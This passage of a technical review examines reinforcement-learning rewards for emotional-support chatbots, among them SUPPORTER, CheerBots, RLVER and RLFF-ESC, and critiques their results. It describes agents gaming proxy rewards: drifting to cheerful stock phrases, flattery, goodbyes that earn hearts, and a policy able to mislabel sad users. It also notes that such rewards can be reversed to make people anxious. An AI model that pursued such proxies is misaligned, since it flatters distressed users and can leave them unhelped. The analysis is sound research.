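sin(π/2 × d) = 0.1 × W / (π/2 × cos(π/2 × T/M))

The gap is about 0.08 at turn 2 and grows to 0.26 at turn 5 and 0.55 at turn 7, unless the response reaches the maximum score of 1 first. From turn 8 on, the right-hand side is greater than 1 and the equation has no solution, so a more positive response always earns more, whatever the user writes next. Elicitation therefore increases, as Zhou and colleagues intended, but late in the conversation only the coherence rewards limit it. This serves a user badly if they wait until turn 8 to mention something terrible.

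The formulas also assume that no conversation lasts more than ten turns. At turn 11 the cosine is negative, so the turn-level reward would be higher for responses whose tone was further from the user's. The average ESConv seeker writes more than ten messages, so anyone who reuses the formulas has to merge messages, cut conversations short or cap the turn number.

### SUPPORTER's results

Zhou and colleagues compared SUPPORTER with versions that lacked one component, and with other models. Liu and colleagues trained BlenderBot-Joint on ESConv, and Bart-Joint replaces BlenderBot with Bart, another pretrained language model.

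| Model | Conversation-level score | Turn-level score | Coherence with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTER | 0.743 | 0.409 | 0.681 |
| Without the emotional-support rewards | 0.664 | 0.391 | 0.660 |
| Random choice of experts | 0.683 | 0.395 | 0.657 |
| BlenderBot-Joint | 0.611 | 0.398 | 0.710 |
| Bart-Joint | 0.635 | 0.402 | 0.723 |

The emotional-support rewards raised the conversation-level score, R_conv, by about 12%. However, the scores in the table are the same rewards that Zhou and colleagues trained SUPPORTER to increase, so the gain shows that training worked, but not that anyone would feel better. MoEL, an older empathy model that often repeated generic cheerful lines, had the second-highest conversation-level score among the compared models, 0.658.

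The turn-level score was only slightly higher for SUPPORTER (0.409) than for Bart-Joint (0.402), which used no reinforcement learning, although the score's weight was ten times as large. With one pick instead of two, the conversation-level score rose to 0.801 and the turn-level score fell to 0.382.

SUPPORTER's responses were less coherent with the context than BlenderBot-Joint's. Zhou and colleagues consider this acceptable because eliciting positive emotion requires sacrificing a little coherence to move away from negative topics. That is reasonable if the user keeps repeating the same thoughts, but a user who came to talk about the negative topic may not want to change the subject.

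The human tests are better evidence because people chatted with the models. Three crowdworkers acted as people seeking support in 100 negative situations from ESConv's test set and chose between pairs of models. They found SUPPORTER more supportive than BlenderBot-Joint in 59.2% of comparisons and less supportive in 34.1%. Against Bart-Joint, the figures were 51.4% and 37.6%. They also found SUPPORTER more coherent than BlenderBot-Joint over a whole conversation, 53.8% to 31.8%, despite its lower automatic score.

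These tests don't isolate the affect reward. The crowdworkers also compared SUPPORTER with a version without emotion experts and with one that picked experts at random, but not with the version trained without the emotional-support rewards. Their preference could come from the experts, the coherence rewards or the general design. To rate supportiveness, the crowdworkers judged which model would be more likely to change a user's emotions from negative to positive, and they did this while acting out someone else's problem.

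Zhou and colleagues print a conversation in which a parent who can't afford Christmas presents for five children rejects the idea of making some, saying "I can not craft" and that the result would be bad. SUPPORTER acknowledges that this is a terrible feeling and then says "it is okay to be proud of yourself for being able to make them." Zhou and colleagues cite this line as an example of elicitation increasing as the conversation deepens. The line is positive, but it contradicts what the parent has just said. The human supporter also encouraged the parent at that point, but first recognised how hard it is to feel that you can't make anything worthwhile.

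Zhou and colleagues list the reward's design as a limitation and say it could be improved, ideally by training a reward model on human feedback. They also suggest that a larger reward model would make the policy less likely to overfit to the reward.

### CheerBots

In *CheerBots*, Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) had already tried a reward in which the user's next message does answer the agent. They trained one model as the agent and another as the speaker, the person who describes an emotional experience. Both learned from EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of about 25,000 short conversations, and the speaker model also gets a description of its assigned situation.

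The agent first detects the emotion in the speaker's message. A second component, the emotion predictor, chooses an emotion for the response, and the agent then retrieves or writes a response with that emotion. The simulated speaker reacts, and the reward is

R = V(speaker's last message) − V(speaker's first message)

where V is valence, here on a scale that includes negative values. "Afraid" has a valence of −0.12 and "joyful" 0.85. This is a change reward over the whole conversation, with the cancellation that such rewards have. During reinforcement learning, only the emotion predictor changes.

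Jhan and colleagues prefer their method to HappyBot's partly because the speaker model produces sentences. A developer can read a simulated reply and judge whether it is plausible, but can't do that with a predicted probability. The simulated speaker is still only a model, and the valence comes from a detector that identified the right emotion 60% of the time on test conversations.

In three-turn conversations, the average reward rose from 0.13 before reinforcement learning to 0.317 for the best agent, which selected from existing responses. In one-turn conversations, it rose from about zero to 0.11. The simulated speakers thus became more positive over three turns even before the agent had learned to cheer them up.

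Training also narrowed the range of emotions in the agent's responses. The emotion predictor's choices were spread fairly evenly before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it favoured a few, such as joyful, proud and caring, because these produced the largest rise in valence. The retrieving agent picked the human listener's actual response out of 100 candidates 65% of the time before this training and 25% afterwards. Jhan and colleagues explain that the predictor now chose a different emotion from the human listener's, so the agent no longer considered the human's response.

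Human raters still liked the results. They read an opening message, a response and a reply to it, then rated from 1 to 5 how much the speaker's "empathy level" had risen. The best agent averaged 3.65, compared with 3.33 for the same kind of agent before reinforcement learning and 3.51 for the human listeners. In direct comparisons, raters judged the agent's response more empathetic than the human's 48.1% of the time and less empathetic 33.2% of the time.

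One example the raters saw helps explain both the high ratings and the problem with the reward. A person says they had a job interview they didn't feel prepared for. An agent without reinforcement learning replies, "Yeah, that can be nerve-racking! How did it go?" and the person says, "Well, honestly I think I blew it." The trained agent instead replies that it may have gone better than they thought and at least they gained some experience. The person answers, "Yeah, I think so. Thanks for the encouragement."

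The second reply is much more positive, so it gets a higher reward. But the first agent's question got the person to say what was wrong, so a supporter could begin to help. The second agent's encouragement may have cheered the other person up, or it may have drawn polite thanks and ended the subject. Neither the reward nor a rating based on three sentences shows which happened.

Jhan and colleagues also warn that someone could reverse the sign of their reward, which increases the positivity of the speaker's messages, and train an agent to make people angry, sad or anxious.

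### Learning from predicted user feedback

Two years after CheerBots, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Grafting Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Emotion Elicitation in Dialog Generation*, went back to predicting the user's sentiment without a simulated speaker. They scored every user message in EmpatheticDialogues from −1 to 1 with VADER, a rule-based sentiment analyser, then trained a model to predict the score of the user's message from the agent's response. The reward is the predicted score minus the user's VADER score before the conversation.

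In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the prediction model takes only the agent's response as input, so "That's great!" gets the same predicted score after a promotion and after a funeral. The user's starting score differs, but it is the same for every response the agent could give at that point, so it doesn't affect which response scores highest. Their "user feedback" is in effect another score for the agent's own words, with weights based on how users typically reply instead of how positive the words are.

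The policy chooses the response's emotion indirectly, by assigning an emotion label to the user. The system then looks up which emotions and kinds of response (consoling, questioning, encouraging and so on) usually follow that emotion. If happy messages usually get happy responses, and happy responses have high predicted scores, the policy could get a higher reward by labelling a sad user as happy.

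Three crowdworkers rated responses to 100 test dialogues. The average empathy rating was 3.82 out of 5 with reinforcement learning and 3.10 without it. For the ability to elicit positive emotion, scored −1, 0 or 1, the averages were 0.75 and 0.35, with moderate agreement between raters (kappa 0.47). These differences are larger than HappyBot's, and unlike HappyBot's comparison, this one isolates reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues left HappyBot out of the human ratings because its code was out of date. For the automatic comparison, they used the version of HappyBot that rewards an improvement in sentiment, which they describe as the best of its three.

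In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a user says that her sister has paid off her house and that she feels envious because she is still trying to pay off her own. The trained model replies "That's good!" and adds that it is a hard thing to do. Zhu and colleagues approve of this reply because it affirms what the sister has done and then encourages the user. The human listener in the dataset also encouraged her but, unlike the model, addressed her envy, saying it was hard to watch someone else reach the finish line first and asking whether she could turn the envy into inspiration.

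### Scoring the agent's words for something other than positivity

A reward based on the agent's own words can favor empathy rather than cheerfulness. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) measures three ways a response can show empathy: reacting emotionally to what the person said, interpreting their situation, and exploring it further. The reward rises as the agent's levels on these get closer to those of the human response in the dataset. With a recently bereaved user, the agent would usually score well by expressing sadness, as the human listener did. The method also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the trained policy moves away from the original language model, because a policy that drifts too far can become incoherent.

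Such a reward avoids the worst failure of the own-sentence reward in HappyBot, but it gives its highest score to a response with the same levels of empathy as the recorded one, whether or not the recorded response helped.

*Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead bases rewards on what happens after the response. Several language models simulate how the conversation might continue, and each response is rewarded according to the simulated continuations. A separate reward model learns from these rewards and is then used to train the agent. Unlike SUPPORTER's rewards, these depend on a continuation that follows the agent's own response, and they take into account more than the next message.

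## Training on the replies of real people

SUPPORTER learned from replies that users had written to somebody else. Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT instead had people chat with the bot itself and based the reward on their replies. The conversations were casual, and the users were not in distress. They described the work in a 2019 preprint, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, and a 2020 paper, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

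### Logged chats as training data

The group put more than 40 chatbots on a website and invited people to talk to them. The bots had different architectures and were trained on film dialogue or casual Reddit conversations. Users could vote each response up or down. The preprint used 14,232 exchanges, each pairing a user's message with a bot's response. By 2020 there were 46,061. Jaques and colleagues removed profanity, one-character messages and invalid input, partly so that the bots wouldn't learn abuse from the public. That left 45,179 exchanges.

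They computed the rewards after the chats had ended, so they could use the same logs with any number of rewards. In 2020 they tried 30 measures and kept the eight that were higher for upvoted responses than for downvoted ones. Two came from the user's reply: its sentiment, as scored by DeepMoji, and signs of laughter such as "ha" and "lol". Two measured how similar the bot's response was to the user's words. The last four rewarded the bot for sounding positive, asking questions, and not repeating itself within a message or across the conversation. The 2019 mix had also rewarded long conversations and the number of words the user typed, but neither measure was higher for upvoted responses.

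That comparison is some evidence that positive replies follow responses people like, but not that people who write positive replies feel better, because nobody asked them how they felt.

### Why unseen responses look too good

Offline learning means training on a fixed set of recorded conversations, so the model cannot try a new response and see how someone reacts. Jaques and colleagues chose it so that they could test a bot before releasing it to the public.

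Their starting point was Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the return from choosing each possible next word. The estimate for one word depends on the best estimate among the words that could come after it:

Q(state, word) = reward + γ × max Q(next state, next word)

where γ is the discount and the maximum runs over all the possible next words. The network estimates well for words that often appear in the logs in that context and badly for words that hardly ever do. Taking the maximum then picks out whichever estimate happens to be too high.

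Suppose a common word has a true return of 0.5, which the network estimates exactly. Twenty rare words each have a true return of 0.3, and the network's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of those twenty estimates will be about 0.86 on average, so the network ranks a worse word above the common one. These bots had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and the largest of 20,000 such errors would be about four standard deviations.

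If a bot overrates a word while training on live conversations, it can say the word, get a puzzled reply and lower its estimate, but a bot learning offline never gets that reply. The error also spreads, because each estimate feeds into the estimate for the word before it. The bots that Jaques and colleagues trained with plain Q-learning produced strings of questions and phrases nobody would say.

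One remedy was to make the estimates pessimistic. The network computed each estimate of future reward five times, each time with a different random part of itself switched off, and used the lowest. The five estimates varied more where the logs had little data, so using the lowest reduced the estimate more there. On its own, this helped only a little.

### The KL penalty

The more effective remedy was a KL penalty. Let p(y) be the probability that the original language model gives to a response y, let q(y) be the probability under the trained policy, and let r(y) be the expected reward. The policy should maximise

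(average reward under q) / c − KL(q ‖ p)

where KL(q ‖ p) is the sum over all responses of q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)). This sum is zero when the two models agree and grows as q gives more probability to responses that the original model finds unlikely. The constant c sets how much reward it takes to justify a departure. Jaques and colleagues used c = 2.

The best policy has a simple form. Combining the two terms gives

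sum over y of q(y) × log( p(y) × exp(r(y)/c) / q(y) )

Let Z be the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/c) over all responses, and define

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/c) / Z

The objective then equals log Z − KL(q ‖ q*). Z doesn't depend on q, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals q*. Each response's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/c). The bots generated text word by word, so the researchers used versions of Q-learning that apply the same penalty to each word.

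In an invented example, a user writes that their sister has stopped speaking to them. The original model has three possible responses, and the network scores the third, a nonsense response, far too highly.

| Response | Old probability | Estimated reward | New probability, c = 2 | New probability, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What happened?" | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.62 | almost 0 |
| "You're the best, it'll all be fine!" | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.0002 |
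| Nonsense | 0.000001 | 3.0 | 0.000004 | 0.9998 |

Without a penalty, the policy would always produce the nonsense. With c = 2, it would do so four times in a million, and the nonsense's estimated reward would have to exceed 27 for it to become as likely as the question. With c = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to prevent the mistake.

The penalty has much less effect on the second response. The original model already gives it a reasonable probability, so making it more common adds little to the penalty, and its probability rises whether or not it helps anyone with their sister. A KL penalty keeps the agent's language realistic, but it can't correct a reward for the wrong thing. In 2019, all the bots that Jaques and colleagues trained on users' reactions moved towards cheerful and supportive phrases, especially the bot rewarded only for making people laugh.

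### What new people thought of the bots

For the 2020 test, 80 paid crowdworkers gave 600 ratings. They chatted with each bot for at least six turns, then rated its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7. The total is the sum of these five scores. The "reactions" column below is an automatic score of how favourably people responded in the chat, where zero is average. The constrained bot chose the best of several words sampled from the original model.

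| Bot | Quality | Empathy | Total | Votes | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reinforcement learning | 2.65 | 3.08 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.23 | 2.28 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, softer maximum | 1.98 | 2.40 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Constrained Q-learning | 1.80 | 2.10 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | 1.53 | 2.58 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
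| Plain Q-learning | 1.30 | 2.18 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

The KL penalty clearly beat the other offline methods. Both bots trained with it got higher total ratings and drew more favourable reactions. Jaques and colleagues emphasise this comparison, which supports their claim to have found a better offline learning algorithm.

However, every trained bot did worse than the original model. The best total among them was 12.18, against 16.03 for the original, a gap of about three standard errors. People also gave the original the most upvotes and rated it the most empathetic. The biggest loss was in diversity, where the best-rated trained bot scored 2.65 and the original 4.05. Jaques and colleagues found that the trained bots repeated themselves more, and they suspect the bots had so little data that they settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

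The bot with the most favourable reactions (0.25) had a total almost five points below that of the original model, whose reactions were slightly below average. The training had raised the reward as intended, but a designer who looked only at the reward would have released a bot that users thought was worse than the original.

### One reward at a time

It is hard to isolate the effect of user sentiment in the combined reward, so the group also trained bots on single rewards, all with the KL penalty. In the 2019 preprint, the bot rewarded for user sentiment had the highest quality score (2.47) and total score (15.40). The bot rewarded for asking questions came second on both (2.29 and 14.71). The margin of error on each quality score was about 0.3 to 0.4, so the lead could be due to chance.

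According to a footnote in the preprint, reinforcement learning did not improve the quality ratings over the original model. The footnote does not give the original model's score, but the appendix of the 2020 paper repeats the ratings with that score included. The original model scored 3.11 for quality and 18.59 in total, above every trained bot.

The main 2020 experiment collected new ratings for eight single-reward bots.

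| Reward | Quality | Total | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 2.60 | 14.40 | 0.05 |
| Word overlap with the user | 2.58 | 14.60 | −0.18 |
| User laughter | 2.53 | 14.28 | 0.01 |
| Up and down votes | 2.53 | 14.53 | −0.07 |
| Avoiding repetition | 2.48 | 15.48 | 0.05 |
| Asking questions | 2.43 | 14.05 | 0.09 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user | 2.05 | 12.85 | −0.11 |
| The bot's own sentiment | 1.90 | 12.05 | 0.14 |

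Jaques and colleagues write that rewarding user sentiment "leads to the highest quality bot". That bot did score highest for quality, but only by 0.02. The margin of error on each score is about 0.5, so the top six bots are indistinguishable on quality. On total score, the sentiment bot came fourth, behind the bots rewarded for avoiding repetition, for word overlap and for manual votes. The researchers also say that signals such as sentiment outperform manual votes, because people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. The rarity is a real problem, but sentiment did not do better than votes on total score.

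The bot rewarded for its own cheerfulness drew the most favourable reactions of the eight (0.14) and had the lowest quality (1.90). People answer cheerful messages cheerfully, so an agent can make a user's replies more positive by being more positive itself. This bot's empathy rating was 3.20, close to the 3.23 of the bot trained on user sentiment, so a designer who asked users only about empathy would not have noticed the low quality. Across all eight bots, the correlation between reactions and quality is about −0.3. Eight points are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but there is no sign that better reactions went with better conversations.

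### From small talk to distress

These experiments show that an affect reward can change how new people respond. In 2019 the bot trained on user sentiment drew positive replies from new users. But the bot trained to get users to type more words did not get new users to do so, perhaps because the logs were too small. A support agent trained on users' sentiment would probably also raise its score with new users.

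They show much less about whether those users would feel better. The crowdworkers came to test chatbots and had no particular distress to relieve. In small talk, people may want little more than a pleasant reply. Small talk also contains few of the painful disclosures that can come before relief, so an agent trained on it would have little evidence that such disclosures were worth encouraging.

The poor ratings may not apply to current models either. The main bots had 76.6 million parameters and kept no more than five utterances of context, while an ESConv conversation has about 30. Much of what people disliked was repetition and clumsy language, which a modern language model would mostly avoid. Such a model could learn to get the same polite replies with fluent, varied flattery, and users might rate it highly too.

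Offline learning would be riskier in emotional support than in small talk. Few logged conversations involve a user in acute danger, so the reward estimates would be least reliable for the messages where a bad response does the most harm. A KL penalty would keep the agent close to the original model in those cases, which is safe only if the original model handles them well.

### Reactions from deployed chatbots

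Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) later used far more data in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, drawing on 3.1 million user messages from the public website of Meta's BlenderBot. They counted a bot's response as good if the user's next message was at least five words long and was labelled joyful by Hartmann's emotion model, which was also used for SUPPORTER's reward. They set the minimum length because classifiers struggle with very short messages, and it also removes many short goodbyes.

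They then trained a model to predict this label from the conversation and the response. The bot wrote 20 candidate responses and sent the one with the highest prediction. Choosing the best of 20 makes no response more than 20 times as likely as before, so it limits drift much as a KL penalty does. Crowdworkers preferred the new responses to the original bot's, with wins exceeding losses by 9.5 percentage points. The share of controversial responses fell from 17% to 8.5%, while the share of insincere ones rose from 20% to 22.5%.

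Pang and colleagues warn that the fall in controversy, though it looks like an improvement, might prevent serious discussion, including of "unfortunate everyday situations", which people often bring to a support agent.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a language model on its users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a response. No classifier has to infer the emotion from text, but only about one response in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety and a KL penalty. They tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on the heart reward and compared the results with a version trained without it. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

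The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million responses. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. However, the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger.

Users often give a heart as they leave, so rewarding hearts encourages goodbyes, much as rewarding a classifier's score does when users close with thanks. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two trained versions, and the one with the larger reward weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the user says their day is going badly, and the original response ends by asking what is on their mind. The response that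 scored higher for hearts leaves out that question, reminds the user that tough times are temporary, and lists resources. This reward therefore discourages exploration, the first of ESConv's three stages.

Han and colleagues report that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, which they offer as evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction. This is a reasonable check for a general chatbot, but it is ambiguous for a support agent, since people may return because the agent helped or because they are still unhappy.

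Meta's more recent work on social chatbots relies less on reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained 15 generations of character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. They built models to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, so annotators' preferences remained the main reward. The researchers kept only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions and used them to select training examples. They call using such signals for reinforcement learning an open question.

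Users also rarely write praise. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified the messages in over a million ChatGPT conversations and found that 1.25% were positive feedback, while 26.5% were new attempts at a request that included some correction. They trained on the corrections. Support users probably express thanks more often than people asking for code, but their corrections, such as "that's not really what I meant", may also reveal more than their thanks.

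Another approach is to ask people how they felt. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses 1,656 recorded video calls, after which participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. A language model splits each rating among the other speaker's utterances, and in one version it also gets descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice. A smaller model learns to predict these scores from the text alone and supplies the reward, again with a KL penalty. An earlier method, *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024), used a hand-written rule that scored an utterance 1 if the listener's expression was positive and 0 if not.

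Crowdworkers compared the resulting models on 100 conversations from ESConv. In 40% of cases, they picked the model trained with facial and vocal cues as one they would talk to again, compared with 18% for a model rewarded for text sentiment and 17% for the untrained model. But they judged 77% of its responses sensible, compared with 92% of the untrained model's. Each model came from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The original ratings reflect people's feelings better than any classifier's score, but they came from ordinary conversations, and the distressed people in ESConv never read the new responses.

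## Training on the replies of simulated users

The users in chat logs were replying to someone other than the agent being trained, and offline learning on those logs overrates responses that nobody has tried. Letting an untrained agent learn by trial and error with people in distress would avoid both problems, but it would be slow and could hurt them. Many developers therefore use a language model to simulate the user. The simulated user replies to what the agent has just said, and it can react to several alternative responses at the same point in a conversation, as the emotion advantage requires.

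### Chatbots trained against chatbots

The only aim of CheerBots was to make its simulated speaker more positive. In the same year, Su, Jhan and colleagues (2021) built a more general version in *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*. They trained a "guiding chatbot" to draw a chosen kind of reply from an "interlocutor", another chatbot whose parameters stayed fixed. They used three interlocutors: a bot trained on film dialogue, DialoGPT (trained on Reddit conversations), and a system that picked its replies from about 100,000 sentences in EmpatheticDialogues.

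The guiding chatbot's reward was

λ × (intention reward) + (1 − λ) × (coherence reward)

The coherence reward is the probability that a separate language model assigns to the response in that context. Without it, the chatbot gave nearly identical responses regardless of the conversation.

The intention reward can be based on anything a program can measure in the simulated user's reply, such as its length or the number of food words. For emotions, a detector gives the reply two coordinates, valence (how positive the emotion is) and arousal (how agitated it is). Joy is at (0.85, 0.15) and fear at (−0.12, 0.79). The chatbot gets a higher reward as the reply gets closer to the target emotion, so a developer can turn an agent that elicits joy into one that elicits anxiety by changing the target's two coordinates.

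Su and colleagues tried eight target emotions, four of them unpleasant. Training reduced the squared error between the interlocutors' replies and the anxiety target from about 1.8 to between 0.70 and 0.78. It brought the replies closer to negative targets than to positive ones, partly because the replies were already fairly positive. The method is not specific to relief, so whether it brings relief depends on the developer's choice of target and on how well the simulated user stands in for a person.

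To find out how well, Su and colleagues had 19 people, mostly students, write replies to the chatbots' responses.

| Chatbot trained against | Words per reply | Error from anxiety target | Food words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 5.82 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| DialoGPT | 6.05 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Film-dialogue bot | 2.74 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Sentence picker | 5.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| All three | 7.21 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

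They conclude that their method can make people write more anxiously. One of the four chatbots clearly did, but two were slightly worse at it than the untrained one. The gap between simulated and real people is clearest in the length of their replies. Training against the film-dialogue bot raised the length of that bot's replies from 3.7 words to 10.1, but people wrote less than half as much to the trained chatbot as to the untrained one. The chatbots that aimed for food words usually asked "What is your favorite food?" whatever the conversation was about.

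### One training conversation in RLVER

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2025) used a large language model as the simulated user and had it keep a running score of the user's emotion from 0 to 100. The simulator came from SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge), a framework that several of them had built earlier that year to test conversational models.

A language model first creates each character's name, age, job, hobbies, habits and way of speaking from three everyday remarks and a personality trait. It then writes a background story about a quarrel or setback, including the solutions that have failed and the kinds of response that would please or annoy the character. The story follows one of eight hidden intentions, which the character must not reveal.

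Suppose a character is a nurse who covered a colleague's shift and got no thanks. Her hidden intention is to receive sincere praise for what she did, and her score is 50. (The nurse and her scores are invented.) Training goes through these steps:

1. The agent responds to her first message with "Have you talked to your manager?"
2. A prompt tells the simulator to analyse what the agent meant, whether it fits the hidden intention, and how the nurse feels about it. The simulator then outputs a change between −10 and +10. Here it is −4, so her score falls to 46.
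3. A second prompt takes this analysis and the new score and produces her reply, "Yes. It went nowhere." The prompt ties her tone to the score. Between 40 and 70 she feels neither positive nor negative, and between 10 and 40 she is fairly negative.
4. The agent responds again, this time with "You stayed four extra hours so nobody on the ward was alone." The change is +8 and the score rises to 54.
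5. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, when it falls to the bottom of the scale, or after 10 turns (one appendix gives 8). The reward is the final score divided by 100.

RLVER rewards the agent with a final emotion score that comes from the user simulator, not from a classifier reading the user's words. The simulator sets the emotion first and then writes a message to match, so sarcasm can't distort the score and polite thanks don't raise it.

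The prompt allows a simulated user to thank the agent and say goodbye once its score reaches 100. This solves the problem of closing thanks within the simulation, because the users who give them are delighted. But many real users say the same words at a score of 30, and the agent gets no practice at telling the two groups apart.

By the prompt's definition, the score also measures whether the character "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue", rather than how distressed it is. The character's goal is to satisfy its emotional needs by talking. Someone waiting for a biopsy result can enjoy a conversation and be just as frightened afterwards, so the reward is closer to a satisfaction rating than to the intensity ratings in ESConv.

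The hidden intentions also affect what the agent learns. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character wants the agent to agree that they were not at fault, and in 57 the character wants praise. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the simulator rewards agreement or praise by design, whether or not the character deserves it. In another 132, the character wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong. The rest want empathy, a listener, an analysis of other people's motives, or advice. An agent that flattered everyone would do badly with many of these characters, so it has to work out what each one wants.

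### What "verifiable" means

The name RLVER refers to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer to a maths problem or runs code against tests. Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable because each change in score follows from written reasoning about the character and their goals, and the conversation. They contrast this with a neural reward model, which outputs a number without an explanation.

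The written reasoning is an advantage because a developer can read why the nurse's score fell by 4 and may disagree with the explanation. DeepMoji gives the developer only 64 probabilities. But a maths problem has an answer that doesn't depend on the program that checks it, while the nurse's −4 is a language model's opinion. Subtracting 4 from 50 is deterministic, but another model might have chosen −1, and there is no answer key to show which is right, so "inspectable" would describe the scores better than "verifiable".

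As evidence that the scores are realistic, Wang and colleagues say that SAGE's final score correlates strongly with ratings of empathy in individual utterances and with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. They don't give figures for the correlations. Even a very high correlation would show that the score reflects how the helper came across, and a helper can come across well without reducing the other person's distress.

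### RLVER's results

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with no special training in emotional support. They trained it with two policy-gradient methods: PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy, and GRPO, which compares several conversations that start from the same scenario. With batches of 32 conversations, 350 training steps use about 11,000 conversations, roughly ten times as many as ESConv contains. They tested the trained models on the Sentient benchmark, which has 100 new scenarios with the same eight hidden intentions, and on everyday small talk.

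| Model | Sentient score | Reached 100 | Ended below 10 | Small-talk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 32% | 14% | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, reasoning before each response | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| GRPO, reasoning before each response | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
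| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |

The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 brought a small model level with much larger ones, and its scores on maths and coding tests hardly changed. The versions that wrote out their reasoning before replying did better with both methods. According to Wang and colleagues, the versions that didn't tended to fall back on stock reassurances.

However, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, but the trained agent had already practised in thousands of conversations with users played by that model, while Gemini and GPT-4o had not. The score of 79.2 shows that the agent learned what raises the emotion score when DeepSeek-V3 plays people with these hidden intentions. The small-talk results are another reason to read that score cautiously, since the best trained model scored 21 points below Gemini and 30% of its conversations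 ended below 10.

Scores also fell when Wang and colleagues made the simulated user more reserved, so that it revealed less and raised its score only when the agent addressed the hidden intention. The ordinary version's score rose after 52.4% of the support strategies they tried, and the reserved version's after 33.1%. The best agent scored 79.2 with the ordinary version and 59.6 with the reserved one.

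An agent trained on the reserved users scored 44.7 with them, lower than the agent trained on ordinary users. Without the reasoning step, it scored only 25.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved users give a weak agent too little positive feedback to learn from. This is a problem for designers because users who give enough positive feedback may be too easy to please.

The trained agents used praise and deep empathy much more than the original model, while advice remained rare. Another language model rated them higher on five skills, including insight and practical suggestions. All the tests of supportiveness in RLVER relied on simulated users or language-model judges, so none shows how a person would react.

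### RLFF-ESC

The emotion advantage covers only the user's next message, whereas the RLFF-ESC method in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* simulates the rest of the conversation.

At a given point, the agent writes four candidate responses. For each one, a simulated user replies, the agent answers, and the conversation continues for up to eight turns. After each exchange, a third model, the critic, judges whether the user's problem has been solved, on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" (−1) to "significantly better" (+1). The simulation stops early if the score passes a threshold. The candidate's reward is

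(critic's last score + 1 / number of turns) / 2

The second term favours quick solutions, and its effect is large early in a conversation. If a user reaches 0.55, just over the threshold, after two turns, the reward is (0.55 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.525. If a user feels much better and reaches 0.8, but after four turns, the reward is (0.8 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.525, exactly the same. People in distress may need those two extra turns to say what is wrong.

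RLFF-ESC then converts each reward to 1 or 0 with a cutoff and trains a small model to predict this label from the conversation and the response. The agent is trained with these predictions as its reward, along with a smaller reward for writing out its reasoning in the required format and a KL penalty. The simulation therefore runs only once, to produce data for the small model.

In training, Qwen2.5-72B played both the user and the critic. In testing, GPT-4o played both roles, which is a better check than RLVER's because the agent had not trained with GPT-4o. The tests used situations from ESConv and from ExTES, a set of dialogues that ChatGPT wrote and people checked. A conversation counted as a success if the critic's score, averaged over ten samples, exceeded 0.5 within eight turns.

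| Method (Qwen2.5-7B) | Success on ESConv | Success on ExTES |
|---|---|---|
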